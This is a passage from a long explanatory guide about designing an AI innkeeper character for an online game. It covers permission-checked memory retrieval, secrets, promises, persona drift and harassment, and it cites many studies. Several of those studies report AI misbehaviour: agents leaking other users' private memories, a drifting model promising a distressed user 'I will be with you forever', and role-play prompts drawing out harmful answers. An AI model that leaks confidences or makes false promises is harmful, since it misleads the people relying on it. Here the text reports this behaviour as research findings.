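Here *L*(*m*) is the list of people who may hear note *m*, and *H* is everyone who would hear the innkeeper's next remark, which is one person in a whisper and everyone present in the common room. If Dana asks aloud whether the innkeeper remembers what she told it, the note stays out of the model's input while Ana is listening, and the innkeeper can suggest a whisper.

### Choosing which notes to retrieve

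With thousands of notes about its regulars, the innkeeper's software needs a way to rank them. An influential method comes from *Generative Agents*, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character kept a running record of what it had seen and done, and software ranked the entries by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

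The software rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1. The recency score fell by 0.5% for every game hour since the entry was last retrieved, so it dropped to 43% of its starting value after a week and about 3% after a month. A language model rated the importance of each new entry from 1 (such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). Relevance measured how close the entry was in meaning to the current situation.

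Suppose Dana whispers to the innkeeper that she is leaving the game, and the next day Ana asks whether something is wrong with Dana. The innkeeper's note of this might score 0.9 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.6. A note that Dana likes cider, which the innkeeper used an hour ago, might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.5. The secret ranks first because the score favors recent, important facts about Dana, and the formula doesn't depend on who is asking. This did no harm in the simulated town, because each character had its own memories and none of them was a real person.

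The score also works badly for obligations. Chidi's parcel note would lose nearly all its recency if Dana stayed away for a month. The software should look up open deliveries by name whenever a player arrives, so that gossip never displaces them.

For everything else, the software should check permission before it ranks notes by relevance. If it picks the ten most relevant notes and then removes the forbidden ones, it may be left with nothing even though the eleventh note was useful and permitted. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a guide to that company's database software, gives this warning and adds that filtering a short list of results doesn't create an access-control boundary. It also points out that storing a user's name with a note doesn't make every later search filter by it. A studio could therefore label all its notes correctly and still have an innkeeper that uses forbidden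 ones.

*AIM* (2026) puts the check in the search index, so a search on Ana's behalf can't reach notes the system has classified as private to Dana. A misclassified note would still get through. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users in which searches of a shared pool returned other users' entries. Separate stores, a filter by owner, or a check on the results could each block the leak. The title of *Authorization Before Context* (2026) sums up the rule that permission comes first.

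### What happens when the model decides

Some developers might prefer to give the model every note and instruct it to be discreet. Gupta and colleagues tested something close to this with GPT-5.6 Sol, giving each person in a team their own agent. Without stored memory, 14.9% to 28.0% of the facts that should have stayed hidden from a person reached that person's agent, depending on how strict the privacy instruction was. The range rose to 35.6% to 50.0% when each agent also had a private store and access to a shared one, and the model chose what to write in each. The count includes facts that were only in a store the wrong person's agent could read, so not all of them came out in conversation. The arrangement is still tempting because agents with memory gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed for their work.

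In the same study, leaks depended heavily on relevance. A single agent that could see everything passed on only 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a useful fact. An innkeeper would probably be discreet about Dana's sister while taking a drinks order, but much less so when Ana asks why Dana is sad.

*GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of 91 long stories set in clinics, offices, schools and households, found similar results. Many people write to one shared memory, and the benchmark measures whether authorised people get answers, whether unauthorised people get secrets, and whether the system still reveals information it was asked to forget. With the whole history in its input, GPT-5.4 answered 89.6% of legitimate requests in the office stories but failed 33.9% of the access tests. Retrieval that took the access policy into account lowered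 those failures to 19.9%, but also lowered legitimate answers to 76.0%. In the medical stories, the same change cut legitimate answers from 91.4% to 37.1% and left access failures near 10%.

Policy-aware retrieval can therefore leave out information people need, and the studio should test for that as well. The inn's task is easier than a clinic's, though, because its software can compare two lists of names, whereas GateMem's systems had to interpret rules about roles and relationships in ordinary language. Keeping a forbidden note out of the input also prevents users from extracting it through repeated questioning, which weakened several models' privacy in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

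### Dana is leaving, and Ana asks about her

On 12 June, Dana whispers to the innkeeper that she will leave the game at the end of the month and hasn't told her friends. The software stores this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Dana says she will leave the game on 30 June |
| Source | Dana, about herself |
| Place | Whisper at the inn, 12 June |
| Who was present | Dana |
| Who may hear | Dana |
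| Expiry | 30 June, or earlier if Dana asks |

"Who was present" is a fact about the past and should never change. "Who may hear" starts with the same names, but Dana can add to it. The expiry date matters because the innkeeper has no use for the plan once Dana has gone. Her friends will notice that she has left, but they won't learn from the innkeeper how long she had been planning to leave.

The next evening, Ana asks whether Dana is thinking of quitting. The innkeeper could reply in several ways:

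| Reply | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Yes, at the end of the month." | Gives away the secret |
| "I promised Dana I wouldn't say." | Shows that there is a secret, and Ana can guess what it is |
| "No, she's staying." | Protects the secret with a lie |
| "I don't discuss other guests' plans. Shall I take her a message?" | Tells Ana nothing new, if the innkeeper always answers this way |

A reply can also reveal a secret while appearing to withhold it. In one of GateMem's tests, an unauthorized relative asks whether a patient's chart concerns dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. Some systems labelled their answer as redacted but confirmed the type of chart in the text.

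The neutral reply hides a secret only if the innkeeper gives it just as often when there is no secret. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana is leaving. If the innkeeper always gives the neutral reply when there is a secret, but only 5% of the time otherwise because it usually says "she hasn't mentioned it", then hearing the neutral reply should raise Ana's estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. If the innkeeper gives the same reply about every guest, her estimate stays at 10%. The standing instructions should therefore require the neutral reply to every question about another player's plans, even when there is nothing to hide.

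Access control makes this easier, because the model that answers Ana has no note about Dana's departure, so the secret can't affect its wording. But the model might still say that it hasn't heard anything. That would be true of the model's input, but Ana would take it to cover everything the innkeeper has been told, and it would mislead her. The instructions should rule out this reply.

Actions can give the secret away too. If the innkeeper refuses Dana's bookings for July, or puts a farewell drink on the counter while Ana watches, Ana could work out the secret whatever the innkeeper says. The software should apply the list of permitted hearers to anything that others can see.

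The neutral reply may leave Ana planning a July raid around someone who won't be there. The innkeeper can whisper to Dana that guildmates are making plans and ask what it may tell them. Dana might allow "Dana isn't available in July" without the reason, much like saying only that the employee is busy from ten to eleven. If she refuses, Ana loses some planning time, which is a smaller harm than taking from Dana the chance to break the news herself.

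### One player's habits in another player's session

Conventions, like secrets, can cross between players. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an agent learns a harmless convention from one person and applies it to another. In one example, a user explains that by "last year" they mean the past twelve months. A later user, who means the calendar year, gets a wrong count and no explanation. In another, an agent on the workplace chat service Slack learns that the "general" channel is only for official announcements. When a different person asks it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, it posts in "random" instead, which reaches half as many people.

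The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and tested each on up to three later tasks that GPT-4o completed correctly when the convention was absent. With the convention in shared memory, 57% to 71% of the later runs went wrong. The researchers chose tasks related to the conventions, so the figures show how easily a convention can spread to related tasks but are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. GPT-4o is also an old model. The kind of error is still worrying, because in one set of medical-records tasks 98% of the failures were wrong answers, which a user might never notice, rather than missing ones.

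A remedy in *No Attacker Needed* is to rewrite each record without personal preferences or local definitions before storing it. On Slack this lowered the rate from 57% to 6%. In the two sets of medical-records tasks the rate fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the cleaning didn't change saved program code, which still contained the conventions. The innkeeper's notes are mostly conversation, so cleaning should work fairly well on them. If Ana has said that "tonight" means after nine, the software can keep that in her own notes and out of the shared ones, so that Emeka doesn't miss a contest that starts at eight.

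A label such as "this is Ana's preference" may not be enough to stop the character from acting on Ana's wishes while it is serving someone else. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents retrieve other users' preferences, marked each with its source, and told the agents to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative. Among the failed tasks, they still found agents acting on another user's preference. Unless the search reserved places for the current user, on average fewer than two of the ten preferences it returned belonged to that user.

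Hu and colleagues propose sharing what agents have learned about doing a task, along with a reminder of which preferences to look up. The preferences come only from the current user's store. At the inn, a shared note could read "newcomers looking for the harbour often miss the bridge; check how much detail this player likes". On a set of coding tasks, Google's Gemma 4 scored 56.9 out of 100 with only the user's preferences, 57.6 with shared know-how added, and 50.1 when it could also see other people's preferences.

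Shared know-how mainly helped users whose agents lacked experience. On web-browsing tasks, it raised the success rate by 4.1 percentage points when the user's agent had never seen the website, but made no difference when the agent already had experience of nearly every site. Emeka would therefore gain most from what the innkeeper has learned with others, and the innkeeper can use that knowledge without assuming he shares Ana's tastes.

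### An accusation that may be false

Suppose Dana tells the innkeeper that Ben cheated her out of 40 coins. An accurate note would read "On 3 May, Dana said that Ben had cheated her out of 40 coins; unconfirmed". If a careless summary reduced this to "Ben is a cheat", the innkeeper might start warning newcomers about him. Game records can confirm whether the coins changed hands, but not what Ben promised in return.

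Repetition can make a weak claim look strong. The survey of memory security describes simulations by Kaneko and colleagues (2026) in which agents repeated or took for granted what they had stored about a person, and the person's replies then reinforced the profile. If the innkeeper tells Ben to keep his hands off the till and he jokes that he can't promise anything, the software may save the joke as a second piece of evidence. The software should record where each claim began, so that five notes based on Dana's complaint count as one source. The same record helps when somebody deliberately plants a false memory.

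The innkeeper doesn't need an opinion of Ben to rent him a bed, so it should keep the accusation out of its ordinary conversations. If Dana agrees, the innkeeper can pass the complaint to the moderator, who can look at the trade and hear Ben's side. If she doesn't, the note should expire after a few weeks. Emeka may then trade with Ben unwarned. But if the innkeeper repeated accusations, any player could damage another's reputation with a single complaint, and the person accused might never find out why others avoided him.

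### When two people share a memory

Ana once beat Ben in a duel in front of everyone in the common room, and she loves to hear the innkeeper retell it. Ben asks the innkeeper to delete the memory. If either of them could delete it alone, Ana would lose a story she values, but if both had to agree, the innkeeper could go on retelling Ben's defeat for as long as Ana enjoyed it.

It helps to decide separately whether the innkeeper keeps a memory and whom it may tell. It should retell the story only to people both users accept. If Ana would let anyone hear it and Ben would let only Ana, the innkeeper can recall it only with Ana, in a whisper. This restricts Ana very little, because she can still tell the story herself.

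Each player can remove their own part of what the character remembers. The software deletes Ben's name and whatever he said, and leaves a note that Ana won a duel that evening. This is imperfect, because anyone who was there will know whom she beat. If the memory makes no sense without Ben, as with a long private conversation between the two of them, the studio has to choose a default. Deletion is probably better, because exposure tends to hurt more than losing an anecdote. The innkeeper should tell Ana before the memory is deleted, so that she can write down her own side of it.

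Records of obligations should be exempt from players' requests to forget. If Ben lost 50 coins to Ana in a bet that the innkeeper witnessed, he can't cancel the debt by asking the innkeeper to forget it. The studio should keep the amount, the parties and the date until Ben has paid, and delete the banter around the bet if he asks. Likewise, a player under investigation shouldn't be able to erase the moderator's evidence.

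### Legal rights to erasure

A studio's rules can't take away players' legal rights. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any company that offers its game to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It lets people have their personal data erased on several grounds, for example when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when it relied on their consent and they have withdrawn it. The company normally has a month to respond. The right has exceptions, including for data that the company needs for legal claims.

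Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, whoever supplied it, so Dana's accusation is Ben's personal data as well as hers. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data even though they were also information about the examiner. Neither Dana's claim nor Ben's automatically overrides the other, so the studio has to weigh them. While Ben disputes the note's accuracy, the regulation lets him require the studio to store it without otherwise using it, which is roughly how a careful innkeeper would treat an accusation.

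Deletion rights differ between laws. California's covers information that a business collected from the person requesting deletion, so it would cover what Dana told the innkeeper about herself but probably not what she said about Ben. It also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, which a small studio may not meet. A studio with players in many places will find it simplest to offer everyone the stronger right.

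Carrying out a deletion is harder than accepting the request. In GateMem's tests, deletion requests arrived as part of the conversation, and the full history stayed in the model's input. GPT-5.4 failed 2.3% of the forgetting tests in the medical stories and 11.4% in the household ones, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 64.9% in the office stories. Telling a model to forget information that is still in its input is a poor substitute for removing it. GateMem also counts a reply as correct if it says the information "has been deleted and is not available". If Ana heard that about Dana, she would learn that there had been something to delete, so the innkeeper should give its usual neutral reply instead.

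GateMem checks only whether deleted information comes back in conversation, but copies can survive in search indexes, caches, backups and summaries. If the software has condensed Dana's whisper into "the guild will soon lose a member", deleting the original note leaves the secret nearly intact. Each summary should follow the strictest limit on who may hear any of the notes behind it. It should also list those notes, so that when Dana deletes one, the software can find and rewrite the summaries that used it. A model trained on her conversations has no such list, which is a good reason to keep private conversations out of training.

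## Keeping promises and staying the same character

Good notes are useless if the innkeeper doesn't act on them. Suppose it tells Ana that the song contest starts at eight and Dana that it starts at nine, gives Emeka the hall it promised Ben, and greets Chidi with formal politeness after months of cheerful insults. The innkeeper has been inconsistent in its facts, commitments and personality, and these failures affect different people.

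The innkeeper should give consistent facts to everyone who might rely on them. It may decline to answer, as it does when Ana asks about Dana's plans, but the answers it gives should agree. This is hard for language models. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) attributes contradictions partly to the lack of an explicit record of the game world, so the model has to reconstruct it from the conversation on every turn. In *Orchestrated Reality* (2026), a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other within 24 turns because the software didn't store which hand it was. The review *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026) found no method that keeps characters coherent over many sessions. The studio should therefore store prices, opening times and the innkeeper's life story as fixed entries, and expect unrecorded details to change.

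A commitment is owed to the person who received it, and that person can waive it. The obligation to keep the same personality is weaker. Regulars have no right to an innkeeper character that never changes, but they have spent months getting to know this one, so the studio owes them some warning before it changes the innkeeper's personality.

### Whether a character can owe anything

The case against is that the innkeeper has no money to pay compensation, the studio can rewrite it overnight, and there may not even be a continuing party to hold to its word. In a small experiment with the model Qwen 3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) found that the internal pattern linked to the assistant's persona was active only while the model wrote its replies. While the model read the user's messages, the same pattern seemed to track the user.

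That experiment doesn't settle much, since people are still bound by their promises while they sleep, and a company without a mind can still owe money. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains the duty to keep a promise by the assurance that one person knowingly gives another. Ben receives such an assurance whatever goes on inside the model, and he may invite guests because of it. But someone must have given it knowingly, and the studio, which let the innkeeper take bookings, is a much clearer candidate than the innkeeper.

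In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took the same view when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The studio therefore owes Ben the hall. "The innkeeper owes Ben the hall" is convenient shorthand, as long as the studio doesn't use it to send complaints to a character that can't resolve them.

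### Ben has the hall on Friday

On Tuesday, Ben asks for the inn's hall on Friday evening and the innkeeper agrees. The software saves this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promised to | Ben |
| What | The hall, Friday 5 June, 7 to 10 p.m. |
| Made | Whisper at the inn, Tuesday 2 June |
| Conditions | Ben pays 20 coins in advance and arrives by 7:30 |
| Who may know | Anyone may know that the hall is taken; only Ben may know who has it, unless he says otherwise |
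| Who can waive it | Ben |
| Status | Paid, not yet fulfilled |

The innkeeper should say "it's yours" only after the software confirms that it has saved the record. Otherwise the promise exists only in the conversation, and the model may have lost it by Friday.

On Thursday, Emeka, who doesn't know about Ben's booking, asks for the hall on Friday for his first party. The software finds the booking and blocks a second one. The innkeeper can reply, "The hall's taken on Friday. Saturday's free, or I can ask whether the other party would swap." The innkeeper gives the same answer to anyone who asks and doesn't name Ben.

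Emeka's party might please ten people and Ben's meeting only three. That would matter if both had asked at once, but after the innkeeper has promised Ben the evening, it is at most a reason to ask Ben if he would move. If the innkeeper reopened bookings whenever a more popular idea came along, nobody could rely on one. The weakness of this rule is that it favours regulars who know to book early, and Ben's guild could reserve every Friday until autumn. The studio should prevent this by limiting how many future evenings one group can hold, not by letting the innkeeper break promises later.

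The innkeeper may break its promise if Ben waives it or fails to arrive by 7:30, if a server fault closes the hall, or if Ben got the booking by deceit. It may also do so if it learns that Ben means to use the evening to humiliate Emeka, in which case it should call the moderator. Nor does it have to keep a promise it had no authority to make, such as a look at next month's storyline. It should not break a promise because someone offers more, a newcomer is persuasive, or the model has forgotten it.

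Even when breaking a promise is justified, whoever broke it usually still owes something. If the server fails, the studio should message Ben immediately so that he doesn't find out when he arrives. It should explain what happened, return his 20 coins and offer him the next free evening. If he has already paid a singer 15 coins, the studio should reimburse that too. If he lied to get the booking, the studio owes him only an explanation and a chance to appeal.

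The innkeeper might also mistakenly tell Emeka that he can have the hall. Ben keeps it because the innkeeper promised it to him first, but Emeka has relied on the innkeeper's word too. The innkeeper owes Emeka an apology and help finding another place for his party, and must not claim that Emeka misunderstood.

### Changing tone without deceiving anyone

The innkeeper can insult Ana and be gentle with Dana, as each has asked, without deceiving either. Tone becomes deceit when it leads someone to believe something false that matters to them. If the innkeeper tells Ana, Ben and Chidi in separate whispers that each is its favourite guest, at least two of them now believe something false. The studio can test for this by imagining Ana reading the innkeeper's whispers to the others. She should find a different tone, but the same prices and rules, and no claim that contradicts what it told her.

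Users seem to mind being one of many. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 302 users of AI companion apps to imagine an update to their companion and rate how much they would mourn the original, on a 100-point scale. The average was 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better at language, and 40 if it could now talk with more than 8,000 other people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. The participants were only imagining the update, and an innkeeper doesn't need to claim to love anyone. Still, the innkeeper can avoid the problem by being warm to everyone and never implying an exclusive bond with anyone.

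An AI character can play a role without lying to the player. When the innkeeper says its grandfather built the inn, it deceives nobody, because players know they are talking to a character in a game. It may also bluff at cards or spread a false rumour of treasure, since players who join this kind of game accept that its characters may mislead them within the story. They haven't agreed to be misled about the world outside the story or about their dealings with the studio, such as what a room costs in real money, whether the studio saves their whispers, or whether the innkeeper made a promise.

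It isn't always obvious to players what is part of the story. If the innkeeper announces that the world ends at midnight, Emeka may wonder whether the studio is shutting the server down. If he asks sincerely, the innkeeper should answer outside the story. When Chidi asks whether the innkeeper would miss him, "the till would" is usually a fair joke. But if he seems to be asking because he has nobody else, the innkeeper should skip the joke and tell him honestly that it is an AI character.

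### How characters drift

A character can change during use even if nobody edits its standing instructions. Persona drift is gradual change in its manner or values that is unintended, unlike change that users teach it through feedback. Researchers usually detect drift by repeating the same test. *SPASM* (2026) asks a character about its concerns, feelings and motives before and during a conversation, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures the distance between those lists. *DynSess* (2026) scores whole conversations from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the character has become unrecognisable or turned into a generic AI.

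In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked test questions after each cut. As the conversations went on, the models got worse at matching the characters' knowledge and style and at staying in character. The decline was steeper when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself. Larger models also drifted, but less.

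The models moved back towards the way they behave with no character assigned, rather than becoming erratic. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished their replies in character from their replies without one. An innkeeper that spends its evening taking orders will therefore probably lose its gruffness sooner than one that tells stories about its youth. The drift had one benefit. At the start, the models answered more harmful requests in character than without one, and this gap narrowed as the conversations went on.

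An AI's manner can start to drift early in a long session. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long working sessions with AI agents, mostly programming. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy a few unrelated questions and then discarded it, so that the questions couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of equal length. In one session tested on 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale of assistant-like manner. A model that normally says it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite language. The change was often present at the first point measured, and summarising the session to save space did not reliably reverse it. The studio therefore shouldn't count on a nightly summary to restore the innkeeper's manner.

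*ANIMASK* (2026) found more encouraging results in simulated stories. Characters with an explicit written description kept average scores of 87 to 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits, and scores did not typically decline under any of six models. This may be because scenes in a story keep reminding the model who the character is, while requests for recipes do not.

### What reduces drift

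The easiest remedy for drift is to repeat the character's description. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four models played students with ADHD. After every four turns, AI judges rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms. Repeating the whole description cut the rate of drift by 35% to 38% compared with doing nothing, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22% to 27%. Waiting until drift appeared worked no better than following a fixed schedule.

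A third remedy cut drift by 87%. A separate model compared the latest ratings with the early ones and wrote a short correction for the behaviours that had changed. For the innkeeper, it might read, "You've stopped grumbling about the weather, and you're apologising too much." The result is promising, but the corrections were based on the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so the 87% figure may overstate how much more natural the character became.

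Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's manner in nearly all the models they measured by adding one short exchange that said who the assistant was and showed how it should answer. Control exchanges suggested that any interruption that reset the tone would produce part of this effect. Training can also help. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewarded a model for staying consistent over whole conversations, which Leins and colleagues say reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

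If the studio adds a second AI character, the two may also start to copy each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents talking to other agents abandoned their roles and mirrored their partners in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Requiring structured replies lowered the rate to 9%.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have looked for drift inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant to get a direction, the assistant axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default character.

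In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing. They moved away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, but it predicted the size of the change from the previous reply much less well. In one conversation, a drifting model told a distressed simulated user, "I will be with you forever", which is a promise no operator can keep.

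Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour with activation capping, which changes the activations *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. For example, if *v* has length 1, *τ* is 5, and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. On prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

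The method is awkward for an innkeeper character, which is meant to be some distance from a helpful assistant. Too strict a cap could make the innkeeper safe and bland. Distance is also a poor measure of a character's values. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Persona vectors, which come from earlier research linked to Anthropic, allow more specific adjustments. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers average a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average when it doesn't. They can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait, or suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model writes. In "preventative steering", they add the vector during further training to reduce the pressure on the model to learn the trait itself,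 then remove the vector afterwards.

These adjustments can have side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied preventative steering to three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against made-up facts left that trait at 77% but cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering against flattery raised that success rate from 8% to 12%. General knowledge scores barely moved in either case, so they didn't reveal these changes. Each result comes from a single run, but a studio that makes its innkeeper less flattering should still check which requests the character now refuses.

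Capping and steering require access to the model's internals, so a studio that rents a model over the internet will usually have to rely on written reminders.

### When the operator changes the character

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without telling them, and companions that had joined in the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

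De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February. Negative posts rose from 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%, and those that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether. People who post on Reddit are probably more attached than the average user, and a before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause. But neither the same weeks of 2022 nor another Replika update showed a similar shift.

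On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Average mourning was 51 out of 100 without a way back and 39 with one, so an option to revert helps but doesn't undo the harm. When the companion hadn't changed, offering a way back raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

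GPT-4o's retirement affected far more people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. It retired the model again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement.

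Among posts that made a demand, 46% included a demand that OpenAI explain itself or take responsibility, 42% included one for access to the model, and only 1% included one for compensation or similar redress. A language model coded the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how it coded the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. Posts with the hashtag also come from people who were already upset. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 27% of a smaller set of 1,482 posts, so even among protesters many objected on other grounds, such as losing a tool they worked with.

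These protests can last for months. In October 2026, eight months after the retirement, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported a new proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights as an archive. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that users complained again in November when OpenAI set that date.

Users' attachment to a character doesn't entitle them to block changes to it. Replika's regulator was worried about children, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. If a character harms people, its operator should change it even if users love it as it is, though the operator can still choose how to make the change.

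### Notice, explanation and continuity

The studio can decide in advance what it owes players for each kind of change. The notice periods below are judgements, since no study has established how much notice is enough.

| Change | Notice | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent safety fix | At the same moment as the fix | Everything the fix doesn't affect |
| New underlying model | 30 days, with a trial room | Name, life story, notes, settings and promises |
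| Retirement of the innkeeper | 90 days | Promises kept or compensated; players can copy their own notes |

The studio should explain, in its own name, what will change, what won't and why. The innkeeper shouldn't have to pretend that nothing has happened or plead with players to accept the change. Jokes are also risky. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which, according to Wu, became part of the dispute.

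Letting players go back to the old version is harder at an inn than in a private companion app, because everyone in the common room meets the same innkeeper. The studio can let Dana keep the old manner in whispers for a while, if that is safe, but not in front of Ben. The trial room lets players meet the new version first and report what is missing. Staff can also replay saved test conversations through both models and adjust the instructions until the new innkeeper sounds like the old one. Even an improvement can unsettle players, as better language skills did in the study by De Freitas and colleagues.

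A studio that rents its model may not control the timing, because the supplier can retire the model, as OpenAI did when it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" from its service for developers on 17 February 2026. That name had pointed to the version then used in ChatGPT, and when Wu was writing, OpenAI had not offered a fixed copy of the later version. A studio should therefore build on a dated version, note its retirement date and test a replacement early. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retired models are often kept in storage, but this is little use to a studio that can't run them.

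Promises are the easiest part to carry over, because the commitment record is in the game's database, not in the model. If the studio replaces the model on Thursday night, Ben still has the hall on Friday, and the new innkeeper should know that before Ben arrives.

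## Responding to harassment

Ben has the hall on Friday, and that evening he may insult the innkeeper that kept it for him, try to make the innkeeper insult Emeka, or insult Emeka directly. Insults aimed at the innkeeper may hurt nobody, unless other guests have to listen to them. If the innkeeper repeats an insult for Ben, the insult hurts Emeka and comes from the studio's own character. If Ben insults Emeka directly, the innkeeper is a witness, and may be the only one late at night.

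| What happens | First response | If it continues | When to tell the moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben insults the innkeeper | Ignore it once, then change the subject | Set a limit, then stop chatting with Ben for a while | If he spoils the evening for other guests |
| Ben tries to make the innkeeper insult Emeka | Protect Emeka by refusing, then change the subject | Set a limit, then stop carrying messages for Ben | If any abuse got through, or Ben keeps trying |
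| Ben insults Emeka at the inn | Protect Emeka by whispering to ask if he wants help, and change the subject aloud | Tell Ben privately which rule he is breaking | If Emeka asks, or Ben carries on |

The innkeeper doesn't withdraw when Ben is insulting Emeka, because that would leave Emeka alone with him. At any stage, it should immediately alert a person to a threat of real violence, a sign that someone may hurt themselves, or sexual talk involving a child.

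### When a player insults the character

A character's reply can affect how the abuser feels. In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) had 98 people insult, threaten or swear at three voice agents. One agent avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. People felt guiltier and less angry after talking to the empathetic agent than after talking to either of the others. But the participants were abusive because the experiment required it, and guilt doesn't always change behavior.

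In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) measured how real users of a voice-assistant chatbot behaved after it responded to their offensive remarks. Empathy worked better than hitting back or a generic evasion. Changing the subject nearly always helped, and so did using the person's name if they had given it. Users offended again in 92% of conversations after a standard evasion, compared with 43% after the best strategy. An innkeeper character might therefore say, "Rough night, Ben? Your guild's been asking about the raid."

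These users were probably alone with the device, but Ben may be performing for his friends. In front of an audience, any colourful reply can reward him, so the innkeeper should keep its answers dull and never repeat the insult. If Ben continues, it can set a limit in one sentence: "I'll talk about the raid, but not if you keep on like that."

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer apps, mainly in case the models have a welfare that matters, which the company considers highly uncertain. The models may do this only when the user asks them to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic told them not to do it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't continue the ended conversation, but can start another immediately or edit an earlier message and go on from there.

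The studio can adopt these limits without deciding whether a model can suffer, because the other guests also benefit when Ben stops getting a reaction. Ben can't start afresh in a new chat, because the innkeeper still remembers him, so the studio needs a substitute. A pause of ten minutes, then one for the rest of the evening, would probably be enough. The pause should cover only conversation, so Ben keeps the hall he has paid for and can still collect a parcel or call the moderator. Julia usually ended its silence towards attackers when they paid it. The studio should avoid that rule, because a rich player could then abuse the innkeeper for a small fee.

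### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite*. Players who defeated Vader could accept his offer to join their squad, then press a button and speak to him in English. Squad members had to take turns speaking to him, according to THESPIKE.GG's *Fortnite's AI Darth Vader*. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model wrote his replies, and other software spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to the use of his voice.

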